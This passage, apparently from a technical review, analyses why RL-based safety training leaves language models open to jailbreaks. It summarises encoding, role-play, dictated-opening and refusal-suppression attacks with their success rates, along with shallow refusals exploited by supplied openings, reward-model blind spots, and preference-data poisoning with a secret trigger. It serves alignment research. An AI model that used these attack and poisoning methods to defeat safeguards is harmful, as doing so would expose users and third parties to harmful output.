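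Lowering $\beta$ has drawbacks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with a small enough $\beta$, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model, but training then tends to collapse the policy onto a few outputs. A weaker penalty also lets the policy drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target of training. A developer could fix the example by changing any of several parts, so a successful fix does not show that the changed part was wrong.

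A more useful question is whether a perfectly trained policy would have complied. A developer who has the reference model can estimate its odds of complying, measure the reward gap and apply the formula. If the perfectly trained policy would also have complied, more training on the same objective won't help. If it would have refused, the objective was adequate and the actual policy failed to learn from it.

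This calculation changes if some compliant answers score higher than others. Suppose that 1% of the reference model's compliant answers to the plain request score as well as a refusal, while the rest score 2 points lower. Perfect training would then leave compliance at about 4% instead of 0.13%, and nearly all the remaining compliant answers would be high-scoring ones. The score gap between a refusal and a typical harmful answer would therefore poorly predict the policy's behaviour.

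### Prompts that training did not cover

The odds formula describes the ideal policy on the prompts in the training set. On other prompts, the policy's behavior depends on how much of the shift in log-odds from training carries over. Suppose the plain request from the example is put in an unfamiliar form, and the reference odds of compliance are still 4 to 1. The policy complies 0.13% of the time if the whole shift carries over, about 7% if half does, and 80% if none does.

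Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's ability to follow requests extends further than its training to refuse them. In their clearest example, the attacker writes a harmful request in a standard text encoding and asks for the answer in the same encoding. GPT-4 complied on 34% of the 32 red-teaming prompts and Claude v1.3 on 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied on only 3%, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its answers were unclear. A more capable model can thus be easier to attack in this way. Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't solve the problem, because each new ability also gives attackers a new form for their requests.

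The same experiments show both the value and the limits of coverage. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed on Claude, while the best one worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the prompts. Other kinds of attack still worked on Claude.

Their other explanation, competing objectives, is that some prompts make safety training conflict with the rest of what the model has learned. One type of attack specifies a cheerful, harmless-looking opening for the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model follows this instruction because its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then complies with the rest of the request because a refusal after such an opening would be very unusual in its pretraining text. Another type of attack forbids the phrases that refusals normally contain.

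Wei and colleagues altered these instructions to check that their content mattered. With GPT-4, telling the model to start with a cheerful opening worked on 22% of prompts, but telling it to start with a neutral greeting worked on 6%. Forbidding typical refusal phrases worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. The sample was small, at 32 prompts, but the differences are in the direction the explanation predicts.

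The odds formula makes competing objectives more precise. A dictated opening raises the reference model's odds of compliance. If the reward model also rewards following instructions, the reward gap between refusing and complying shrinks too. Both effects can occur on prompts that training covers, so adding more prompts of the same kind might not be enough. Wei and colleagues make a similar point about InstructGPT, whose training objective included the KL penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text. They conclude that this objective builds in some trade-off between safety and pretraining.

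Still, the experiments do not show that either effect occurred. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data or reward models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. GPT-4's safety training may have lacked attacks that dictate an opening. The same attack never worked on Claude, which fits this reading, since two models with similar objectives would otherwise probably share the weakness. Lambert and Calandra classify both explanations as a mismatch between reward, policy and evaluation, but this category is too broad to help identify the cause.

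Later work has mostly refined the two explanations without separating them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reworks them by mapping the domains of language that training covers. Combined attacks are especially hard for training to cover, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques. Wei and colleagues' strongest combination worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report the same pattern in a very small test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where combining techniques raised success from one of seven categories of harm to five.

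### Answers that training did not sample

Even when the training set contains the right prompt, the policy learns only from the answers it samples. This matters especially in group-based reinforcement learning, where the policy samples several answers to each prompt. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose the policy refuses a certain jailbreak 5% of the time, and the algorithm samples four answers. The chance that all four comply is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they score −1.0, −1.2, −1.5 and −1.9, the average is −1.4, so the algorithm makes the first two answers more likely and the other two less likely. A refusal might have scored 0.6, but the update contains no information about it. The reward model has scored every answer correctly, but the policy has only learned to prefer its less harmful answers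 to its more harmful ones.

The other 19% of groups contain at least one refusal, which scores well above the average and is strongly reinforced. A policy trained on this prompt many times will therefore probably learn to refuse it. Learning to refuse is much harder when refusals are rarer, as the following chances of drawing no refusal show.

| Policy's chance of refusing | 4 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
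|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

In the bottom row, the reference odds are 10,000 to 1. With groups of four, only about one group in 2,500 would contain a refusal. The policy is therefore least likely to sample the right answer on the prompts that most need correction. If the reward only distinguishes safe from unsafe, as in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* experiment, four harmful answers all get the same score, and comparing them provides no training signal.

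Algorithms that compare each answer with a predicted score, instead of a group average, have a similar weakness. If the prediction for this prompt settles at −1.4, the least bad harmful answers again score above it. Training can also narrow sampling over time. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, policies that maximize average reward routinely collapse onto a small subset of outcomes, even when other outcomes are about as good.

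A developer can avoid the problem by supplying refusals from elsewhere, for example by first training the policy to imitate written refusals to similar prompts. DPO also avoids it in a sense, since each comparison contains a preferred answer whether or not the policy would have produced it. But having the right answer in the data does not guarantee that the trained policy will give it a higher probability than a wrong one.

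### Training that stops short of its target

Chen and colleagues used ranking accuracy to measure how far trained policies fall short of the ideal. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It differs from the accuracy of a reward model or of DPO's implicit reward.

Most of the preference-trained models that Chen and colleagues tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. For four models, they also calculated an idealized accuracy, which a model would reach if training optimized its objective perfectly. They calculated it from the reference model and the actual proportions of people who preferred each answer.

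| Model | Actual accuracy | Idealized accuracy | Actual, adjusted for length | Idealized, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The idealized figures are medians over a range of values of $\beta$. The unadjusted accuracies fall below 50% partly because people often prefer longer answers, which tend to have lower probability. Even after the adjustment, these models rank the pairs hardly better than chance, and their accuracies are 19 to 44 points below the idealized figures.

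Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the reference model's initial rankings, which DPO rarely reverses. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers and followed individual training examples. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss fell mainly because the model grew more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly. Training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point and the model began to overfit.

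They also derive how low the DPO loss on a pair has to fall before the ranking changes. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by odds of $k$ to 1, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss is at most

$$\log\left(1 + k^{-\beta}\right)$$

Training starts with a loss of 0.69. Suppose the reference model's odds of complying are 4 to 1 for a plain request and 10,000 to 1 for a jailbreak. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the loss has to fall to 0.53 on the plain request and 0.095 on the jailbreak before refusal is as likely as compliance. If it falls to 0.2 on both, the policy complies with the plain request less than 1% of the time, but the odds are still about 24 to 1 that it complies with the jailbreak.

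A 60% ranking accuracy does not mean that 40% of answers are harmful, because most of the pairs have nothing to do with jailbreaks. Each comparison also concerns two particular texts, whereas a policy can refuse in many different words. Chen and colleagues analysed the cause of poor ranking only for DPO. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning, ranks pairs about as badly, but the reason could be different. Higher ranking accuracy also does not always come with better answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, both improved at first, but later in training the answers got worse while ranking accuracy kept rising.

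The results do establish that a policy can be far from the solution its training objective defines. The backdoor experiments by Rando and Tramèr show the same gap in the opposite direction, because corrupting the reward model often failed to corrupt the policy.

A developer may not notice the problem from the average reward during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) shows that the penalized reward falls short of its maximum by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the actual policy and the ideal one. In the plain-request example, a policy that always complies would lose 1.65 points on that prompt. If one in 1,000 training prompts were like this, the average would drop by less than 0.002 points, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary training fluctuations.

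### Refusals that are only a few words deep

A policy can also learn refusals that satisfy the reward on every answer it gives but fail under attack. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. In an extreme case, a model would never begin a harmful answer but would always finish one if given its opening words.

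The shortcut is available because pretraining has already taught models how to continue a refusal. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to the original Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B models, which had no safety training, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama gave harmful answers 69% of the time and Gemma 85%. When the researchers began the answers with a short refusal, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the model and the wording. A model therefore needs to learn little more than how to start a refusal. The safety-trained versions do seem to rely on such openings, since each began with one or two stock phrases in about 96% of cases.

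Qi and colleagues then examined which parts of an answer safety training had affected most. They took harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the next-token probabilities of the original and safety-trained models at each position. The KL divergence between them was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. If an attacker can get past those first tokens, the rest of the answer depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers when it had to start the answer itself. When it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57%.

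A policy can comply with a harmful request even under a correct reward because reinforcement learning scores the policy's own answers. Once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes continuing one. A policy that would continue a harmful opening then gets the same scores as one that would break off and refuse. Human-written example answers don't help much either, since they rarely begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal.

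The ideal policy would not necessarily be shallow. The odds formula also holds after a harmful opening, where it compares continuing to comply with switching to a refusal. If the reward model prefers the switch, perfect training reduces the odds of continuing. But those odds may be very high before training, because texts that start to explain something rarely stop to refuse. If they are 10,000 to 1 and switching scores 2 points higher, even the ideal policy continues 77% of the time. A harmful opening can therefore involve both poor coverage of answers and a reward gap that is too small.

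To find out whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these together with ordinary requests. In half of the cases the refusal came at once, and in the other half it came after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
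| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42% | 3% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57% | 5% |
| Optimized text added to the prompt | 37% | 18% |
| Repeated sampling with altered settings | 55% | 11% |

The change reduced general usefulness only slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. Supplied openings nearly stopped working, as expected, because the new examples closely resemble that attack. The optimized text still worked about half as often as before, so shallow refusals are unlikely to explain all of its success. Fine-tuning attacks, which change the model's weights and so are not jailbreaks in the usual sense, also point to the first few tokens of the answer. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 89%, but only to 5% when Qi and colleagues strongly limited how much training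 could change the first five tokens.

Later papers have tried to explain why training concentrates on the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The first words of a refusal are unlikely under the original model, so training corrects them strongly. The later words follow naturally from the first and need little correction, and each further update changes their probabilities only slightly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the concentration to the structure of the loss, arguing that early tokens get a stronger training signal whatever the method. On either account, the cause is how the policy learns, so a better reward model would not remove it.

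Common training methods tend to produce this concentration, but developers can counteract it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version on 200 harmful answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly overall. Between token positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong. The models trained with the staged version also resisted supplied openings better.

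Models that reason before they answer are a harder case, because their first tokens are no longer the start of a refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and finds that they differ greatly from the original model throughout the text on harmful requests, but only slightly on general requests. The new format can cause part of such a difference. In the experiments for *ShallowDefend* (2026), models that first assess a conversation and then commit to a decision differed from the original model at every position, even before their safety training. The safety training mainly changed the assessment and the tokens around the decision, and its effect faded after that.

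When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. The training had also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant, but its safety still depended heavily on that one decision, which now came later in the text. A policy may also continue past that point even though its internal state still registers the harm, as *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found deep inside harmful answers.

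## Reward model blind spots and whether the policy learns them

A policy can fail even when its reward is sound, but reward models also have blind spots. It is harder to show that training passes these blind spots on to the policy than to show that they exist. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers deliberately introduced the flaw.

### How often reward models misrank harmful answers

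Good reward models are now right most of the time on plain harmful requests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on several skills, including safety. For each of 450 safety prompts, a model scored one answer that declined the request and three that complied. It passed only if the refusal scored highest, which is a demanding test because the reward gap has to be positive against all three harmful answers. Random scores would pass 25% of the time. The 21 top models listed in the paper, some of which are general language models acting as judges, passed between 88% and 97% of the time.

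Reward models with these scores can still have blind spots. Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3-4B passed 92% of the safety prompts, but Liang and colleagues, who used it for ARES, found it right on only 79% of DoNotAnswer, another set of requests that a model should decline. Their repair raised this to 95%. The benchmark's requests are also undisguised, so a reward model could pass 97% of them and still fail on one particular disguise. Comparable figures for jailbreak prompts are hard to find.

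The closest recent evidence comes from safety classifiers, which can serve as reward models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the decision model that the Commonwealth Bank researchers used to recheck their judge. Jev gives the probability that an answer is harmful. Of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, it passed 30 (11%) as safe with at least 93% confidence. A later version made 29 such errors. The earlier version never labelled a safe answer harmful with that much confidence.

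At comparable settings, the open classifiers Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard confidently passed 11% and 12% of the harmful answers. Of the 30 that Jev had missed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, each would have missed only three or four of them. Scoring models from different developers can therefore share many blind spots.

### Searching for mistakes

A benchmark contains only the answers that its makers thought to include. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for mistakes by using the reward model's own scores to steer the writing of an answer. Their method, REFORM, needs a policy that readily writes harmful text, so they first train one on comparisons with the labels reversed. At each step this policy proposes its likeliest next tokens, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

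$$r_\phi\big(x, [y_{<i}, y_i]\big) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $y_i$ is the candidate token, $\pi^{-}$ is the policy trained on reversed labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts relative to the score. Reward models are trained to score finished answers, so their scores for unfinished ones are only approximate. Pathmanathan and Huang keep a completed answer if it outscores the one that labellers preferred. They also reverse the search, using a normal policy and seeking the lowest scores, to find safe answers that the reward model scores low.

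In one of their examples, a user asks for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gave 3.3 to the harmful answer marked as preferred in the training data and −1.2 to a refusal that the search produced, so the reward gap is −4.5. Both original answers are harmful, so the reward model could not learn anything about refusing from that comparison. However, the refusal is full of misspellings and stray capitals, which are some reason to give it a lower score.

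Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected comparisons to the training data, about 4,300 for one dataset and 7,400 for another, and trained new reward models from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% and from 68.8% to 67.0%. But the new models generally lost less accuracy when a language model altered the answers by making them wordier, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words.

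After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the corrected reward model was only slightly less harmful than the one trained with the original, according to ratings by Google's Gemini. Perhaps the original policy had never learned most of the mistakes that the search uncovered. The experiment can't confirm this, because the search finds only some of a reward model's mistakes, and the ratings cover ordinary test prompts, not jailbreaks.

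### Whether the policy gives the misjudged answers

A mistake can affect training directly only if the policy gives the answer in question. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, base a measure called SEAM on this idea. They collect answers that the reward model misjudges, multiply the probability of each under the policy by the size of the mistake, and add up the results:

$$\sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x)\,\max\big\{r_\phi(x, y_i) - r_\phi(x, y_{\text{good}}),\; 0\big\}$$

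Each $y_i$ is a poor answer and $y_{\text{good}}$ is a known better one. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 4 points, but the policy gives it once in a million attempts. That mistake adds 0.000004 to the sum. If the reward model overrates another answer by half a point and the policy gives it one time in ten, the mistake adds 0.05, or 12,500 times as much.

Deliberate attacks on a reward model mostly reveal mistakes on answers that a policy would almost never give in training. Lu and colleagues used standard attack software to alter good answers until the reward model misjudged them. Adjusted for length, the log-probability of these answers under the policy was between −9.2 and −9.9, compared with −1.8 to −3.1 for poor answers obtained in more natural ways, such as asking GPT-4 to write them. If length means the number of tokens, a typical token in the attack answers had a probability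 of 1 in 10,000 or less, compared with 5 to 16% in the others. REFORM partly avoids this problem by choosing only among tokens that are likely under a policy, although for harmful answers it uses a policy trained to be harmful.

Reward models also misjudge answers that policies do give. Lu and colleagues had two policies of different quality answer 1,000 questions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, then asked people to choose the better answer in each pair. Their best reward model disagreed with people on 35% of the pairs according to the paper's abstract, and on about 40% according to its detailed results. It had done well on prepared comparisons. Agreement stayed at about 60% for models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

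This mismatch concerns general preferences, not safety. Many of the pairs were probably close calls, so reward models are unlikely to rank harmful instructions above refusals nearly as often.

But the mismatch did affect training. Reinforcement learning produced a better policy when Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and people disagreed. Removing the 20% of prompts with the worst SEAM values improved results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. For general quality, at least, the policy does learn some of the mistakes the reward model makes when scoring its answers.

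But a reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to what the policy will learn from it. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those with overall benchmark scores anywhere from 50% to 69% produced policies of about the same quality. Some reward models with higher scores produced worse policies because the reward model and the policy were built on different base models. These results are averages over nine general tests, so they do not measure how well each policy refused.

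### A blind spot planted on purpose

Researchers rarely know exactly which prompts a natural blind spot covers or how often training used them. Rando and Tramèr avoided this problem by simulating a malicious labeller who marked harmful answers as better whenever a secret trigger appeared. They corrupted Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons in this way, fitted reward models to the data and used those models to train Llama 2 policies.

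| Comparisons corrupted | Accuracy of the 7B reward model on prompts with the trigger | Policy harmful when it sees the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 1% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 38.2% | Only after a second pass of reinforcement learning |
| 4% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Corrupting 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the data, was enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful answer in most triggered pairs. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed between 74% and 75%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Changing the trigger or corrupting only the most harmful conversations made little difference. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was about as easy to corrupt.

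The policy was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr tested it on 224 prompts with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that it wouldn't affect the scores. Because they looked for a general shift in scores, they could have missed a few extra harmful answers at corruption rates below 5%.

The reward model's accuracy cannot explain why the policy became harmful at 5% corruption, because accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points between 4% and 5%. Rando and Tramèr point to two other effects of adding corrupted comparisons. The reward model becomes more confident in its wrong rankings, so the harmful answer scores higher by a larger margin. The trigger also appears more often in the policy's training, because reinforcement learning reuses the prompts from the comparisons. This gives the policy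 more chances to learn that harmful answers score well. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the method tolerates some corruption because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among ordinary labellers.

The experiment at 3% corruption helps separate these effects. The policy was still safe after one pass of reinforcement learning, but after a second pass with the same level of corruption, it was harmful when the trigger was present. Extra training made the difference, so the reward model was already bad enough to corrupt a policy. A policy can therefore fail to learn a reward model's blind spot because training stopped early.

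Two passes at 3% corruption worked less well than one pass at 5%, although they showed the policy slightly more triggered prompts. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the corruption rate matters more than the total number of triggered prompts. One plausible reason is that the other prompts train the policy to refuse. A second pass repeats that training too, whereas a higher corruption rate increases the share of triggered prompts.

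When the policy did learn the blind spot, the trigger produced harmful answers even on topics that the corrupted prompts had not covered. Policies that only imitated the preferred answers in the same corrupted data did not generalize this way, which suggests that reinforcement learning was responsible. When the researchers corrupted only conversations about murder, 3% was enough, but the trigger then had little effect on other harmful topics.

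A planted trigger differs from a natural blind spot, so the 5% threshold could be too high or too low for natural ones. The trigger is a fixed string, which gives the policy a clear signal. A natural blind spot, such as leniency towards harmful advice in fiction, has no single marker, so it might be harder for the policy to learn. But the policy can already recognise fiction and may often give harmful answers in that form, which would make the behaviour easier to reinforce.

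A more serious difference is that Rando and Tramèr included prompts with the trigger in both stages of training, while reinforcement learning may never use the prompts that would expose a natural blind spot. Their reward model also learned from comparisons of other models' answers, not the policy's own. They warn that the results could differ if developers collected comparisons from the policy as it trained. The experiment shows that a policy can learn a blind spot, but it does not measure how often policies learn natural ones.

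### A natural test in low-resource languages

Jailbreaks that translate a request into a language with little available text are a more natural case. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated malicious prompts and gave them to GPT-4. Of the answers that addressed the request, 25% to 38% were harmful in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Urdu, compared with at most 2% in high-resource languages such as Spanish.

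To look for the cause, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons, machine-translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate good answers, then fitted a multilingual reward model and used it for reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model.

| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 63.3% | 49.4% |
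| Harmful rate of the original model | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Harmful rate after supervised training | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Harmful rate after supervised training and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |

(Some of the reductions printed in the paper do not match these rates, so the comparisons here use the rates themselves.)

The start and end of this process suggest that the reward model is at fault. In high-resource languages, it was right more often than not, and the harmful rate fell from 77.4% to 66.0%. In low-resource languages, it did no better than chance, and the rate fell only from 80.4% to 78.0%.

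The supervised stage, which uses no reward model, cut the harmful rate by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages but by only 10 in low-resource ones. Something other than the reward model was therefore already making low-resource languages harder to fix.

Reinforcement learning then made both groups worse, by 8.6 points in high-resource languages and 7.4 in low-resource ones. The difference between the groups shrank slightly, from 13.2 points to 12.0, but it should have grown at this stage if the reward model's weakness in low-resource languages had caused it. The reward model may well have caused some harm, since the policy got worse under it, but this happened even in the high-resource languages, where the reward model was right 63% of the time.

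Shen and colleagues built both the policy and the reward model on Llama 2, and they suspect that it saw too little text in low-resource languages during pretraining. This would explain the weaknesses in both models. A jailbreak in Hausa could then involve both weaknesses without one having caused the other. Their evidence is limited, however. When they started from a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, supervised training left the harmful rate 2.4 points lower, but the improvement was the same for high- and low-resource languages.

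The experiment has other weaknesses. Accuracy near 50% means the reward model gave almost no guidance, not that it consistently preferred harmful answers. Translation errors may explain part of the low accuracy, since any reward model would struggle to rank two garbled answers. The harmful rates also leave out irrelevant answers, which made up 62% to 76% of all answers for the models in the table.

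Newer models do not all have the same weakness. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refuses 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish, which Shen and colleagues class as a high-resource language. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

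These comparisons test only policies. *MPO* (2025) does report smaller reward gaps in lower-resource languages for three open models, but it calculates them from the policies themselves, so the gaps cannot show whether a separate reward model was at fault.

### Training a policy on a flawed judge

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing whether policies learn natural blind spots. They used Jev as the reward, knowing from their earlier test that it confidently passes some harmful answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with group-based reinforcement learning. Harmful requests, some from WildJailbreak, made up 40% of the training prompts. For these requests, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was harmful.

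To see whether the policies were learning to exploit Jev's mistakes, the researchers checked the answers with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard. They measured the share of all answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe but Jev confidently passed. This share should have grown if the policies were learning to exploit the mistakes, but it fell in all 11 runs with this reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama experiment, it fell from 1.48% early in training to 0.54% later.

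Harmful answers that Jev could detect usually declined faster than those it missed, so the missed ones made up a growing share of the remaining harm. Suppose 6% of answers are harmful at first and Jev misses a quarter of them, or 1.5% of all answers. Later, 1.2% of answers are harmful, and those Jev misses are 0.5% of all answers. The missed answers now make up about 42% of the harmful ones, even though the policy produces them only a third as often as before. A researcher who examined only the finished policy might conclude that it had learned to exploit the reward model.

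The result was different when Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability to pass or fail. The harm that Jev confidently passed rose in both Llama runs with this reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Jev and its weaknesses were the same, so the form of the reward seems to matter.

A likely reason is that Jev's probabilities can favour a refusal even when it classifies a harmful answer as harmless. If it gives the harmful answer a 5% chance of being harmful and a refusal a 1% chance, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.99. This gap pushes the policy towards refusing. With rounding, both answers get a reward of 1 and the gap disappears. So Jev's confident mistakes are not necessarily blind spots in the strict sense, because the refusal may still score higher. Rounding also leaves fewer prompts to learn from. With rounded rewards, all eight sampled answers got the same reward for 92% of the harmful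 prompts, compared with 70 to 75% with unrounded probabilities.

Standard jailbreak tests would not have revealed the problem. On HarmBench, the original Llama model gave harmful answers to 28.7% of requests. Training with the rounded reward reduced this to about 16.5% in both runs, while using the probability as the reward reduced it to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other. A policy can evidently become safer overall while giving more of the harmful answers that its reward does not detect.

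Using WildGuard's probability as the reward may have produced another case. Qwen3Guard detected no increase in harmful answers that WildGuard passed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detected one in both runs. In one run the increase was statistically significant, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. If WildGuard gave too much weight to the opening, training would have rewarded this pattern.

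People would probably call fewer of these answers harmful than the classifiers did. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from two of the runs that used Jev's probability. Among the answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% were harmful according to the final labels. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both called one of Jev's confident passes harmful, so many of the cases were borderline. They did not check any answers from the runs with the rounded reward or with WildGuard, so some of the apparent increase in harm in those runs could come from classifier errors.

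Stronger judges alone would not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten answers that Jev confidently passed but humans ultimately labeled harmful.

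## The claim that jailbreaks are a reward problem

Most developers keep their reward models private, so outside researchers can rarely test them for blind spots. In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead try to infer the reward from the policy's behaviour. They conclude that reward misspecification, in which the reward ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, is the "primary cause" of language models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. This amounts to claiming that most jailbreaks come from blind spots, which they suggest arise from noisy preference labels and from rewards that generalize badly to prompts outside the training data. If they are right, developers trying to prevent jailbreaks should put most of their effort into preference data and reward models.

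### Inferring a reward from a policy

The argument starts from the formula for the policy that perfect training would produce. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the implicit reward. If training was perfect, anyone who knows both models' probabilities and $\beta$ can compute the exact reward gap without seeing the reward model.

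Xie and colleagues apply this reasoning to any model fine-tuned from a reference model, whatever the training method. They leave out $\beta$, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign, and call the result ReGap:

$$\text{ReGap} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)}$$

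This is the reward gap with the implicit reward replacing the reward model's score. It can also be calculated by dividing the reference model's odds of giving the harmful answer over the safe one by the policy's odds, then taking the logarithm. Some invented odds illustrate this.

| | Reference model's odds of the harmful answer | Policy's odds of the harmful answer | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 to 1 | 1 to 80 | log(4 × 80) = 5.8 |
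| Jailbreak A | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 | log(5 ÷ 10) = −0.7 |
| Jailbreak B | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 | log(100 ÷ 10) = 2.3 |

On the plain request, training moved the odds strongly towards refusal. With jailbreak A, the policy favours the harmful answer more strongly than the reference model did, so ReGap is negative and Xie and colleagues would call the reward misspecified. The policy's odds are the same with jailbreak B as with A, but ReGap is positive because the reference model favoured the harmful answer more strongly than the policy does.

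### How well ReGap identifies jailbreaks

Xie and colleagues first tried ReGap on models with a known fault. They used five versions of Llama 2 7B, each with a different planted trigger of the kind that Rando and Tramèr studied, and took the original Llama 2 7B as the reference model. Without a trigger, ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts. Adding a trigger from one of the other models raised that share to about 40%, and adding the model's own trigger raised it to nearly 99%.

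Xie and colleagues then compared ReGap with target loss on ordinary jailbreaks of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model built on Llama 2. Researchers often use target loss to judge how promising an attack is. It is low when the policy gives a high probability to a chosen harmful answer. The comparison used AUROC, which here is the chance that a measure ranks a random successful jailbreak ahead of a random failed one. ReGap scored 0.97 and target loss 0.82, while guessing would score 0.5. Nearly every prompt with a negative ReGap succeeded, but many prompts with a very low target loss failed.

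Most of the other models they attacked showed a similar pattern. ReGap was positive for plain harmful requests, but adding attack text lowered it to around zero, and nearly half of the values were negative.

### What a negative ReGap leaves open

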